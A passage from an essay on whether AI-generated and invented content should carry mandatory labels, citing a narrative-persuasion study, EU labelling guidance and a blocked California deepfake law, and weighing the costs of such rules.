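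"Fictional" is the most accurate label for most of the material that leaks, and almost no law requires it. With that label, readers of *The Denver Post* would have known that the Littleton murder was invented. But the label has less effect on attitudes than one might hope. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a young girl in a shopping centre. Some thought it was a news report and others thought it was fiction. The two groups were about equally absorbed, and the story affected their beliefs, for example about the treatment of psychiatric patients, to about the same extent.

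A more specific notice, such as "Invented patient, generated for software testing, medical details not checked", would fit on one line of Everett's record. A researcher who read it would know not to count her as a patient, and a student would know not to copy the dose. The European Commission's code encourages companies to add details about what AI has changed, but its labels are meant to inform people about where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy.

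### The case for and against mandatory labels

The best argument for mandatory labels is that many people who spread generated fiction don't intend to deceive. They may leave out a label because they haven't thought about it or because an unlabelled video attracts more viewers, and a fine can give them a reason to include one.

Regulators can also enforce a rule about origin by establishing that a company used AI, without deciding whether a disputed political claim is true. If labels are normal, removing one becomes a deliberate act that courts and employers can deal with. People may also reasonably want to know that a voice or face is synthetic, even if the content contains nothing false.

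Opponents can reply that labelling rules mainly burden honest publishers. A newspaper that labels an accurate summary loses readers' trust, while a fraudster ignores the rule and may benefit if people trust unlabelled content more. If nearly everything contains some AI and is labelled, people will also stop noticing the labels. The EU's editorial exemption reduces these problems for text, because a publisher can avoid the label by checking the work.

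Labels can also interfere with expression. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes that required even parodies to carry a notice. On one parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, the required text would have been too large to fit on the screen. The EU's lighter rule avoids this problem for obvious satire, but the Commission excludes ambiguous works from it, so it gives less help to a film-maker whose work depends on the audience being unsure for a while.

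The evidence so far suggests that labels about origin are worth requiring where origin matters, as with a cloned voice or a fabricated video of a real person, but that they protect much less against invented events. A law aimed at those would require anyone who publishes invented people or events in the form of news, documentaries or records to label them as invented, whether a person or a model wrote them. Such a law would have covered every video on True Crime Case Files. It would need exceptions for April Fools' jokes and for novels written as diaries. Officials would also gain the power to decide which reports are fiction, and a government could use that power against journalists it dislikes.
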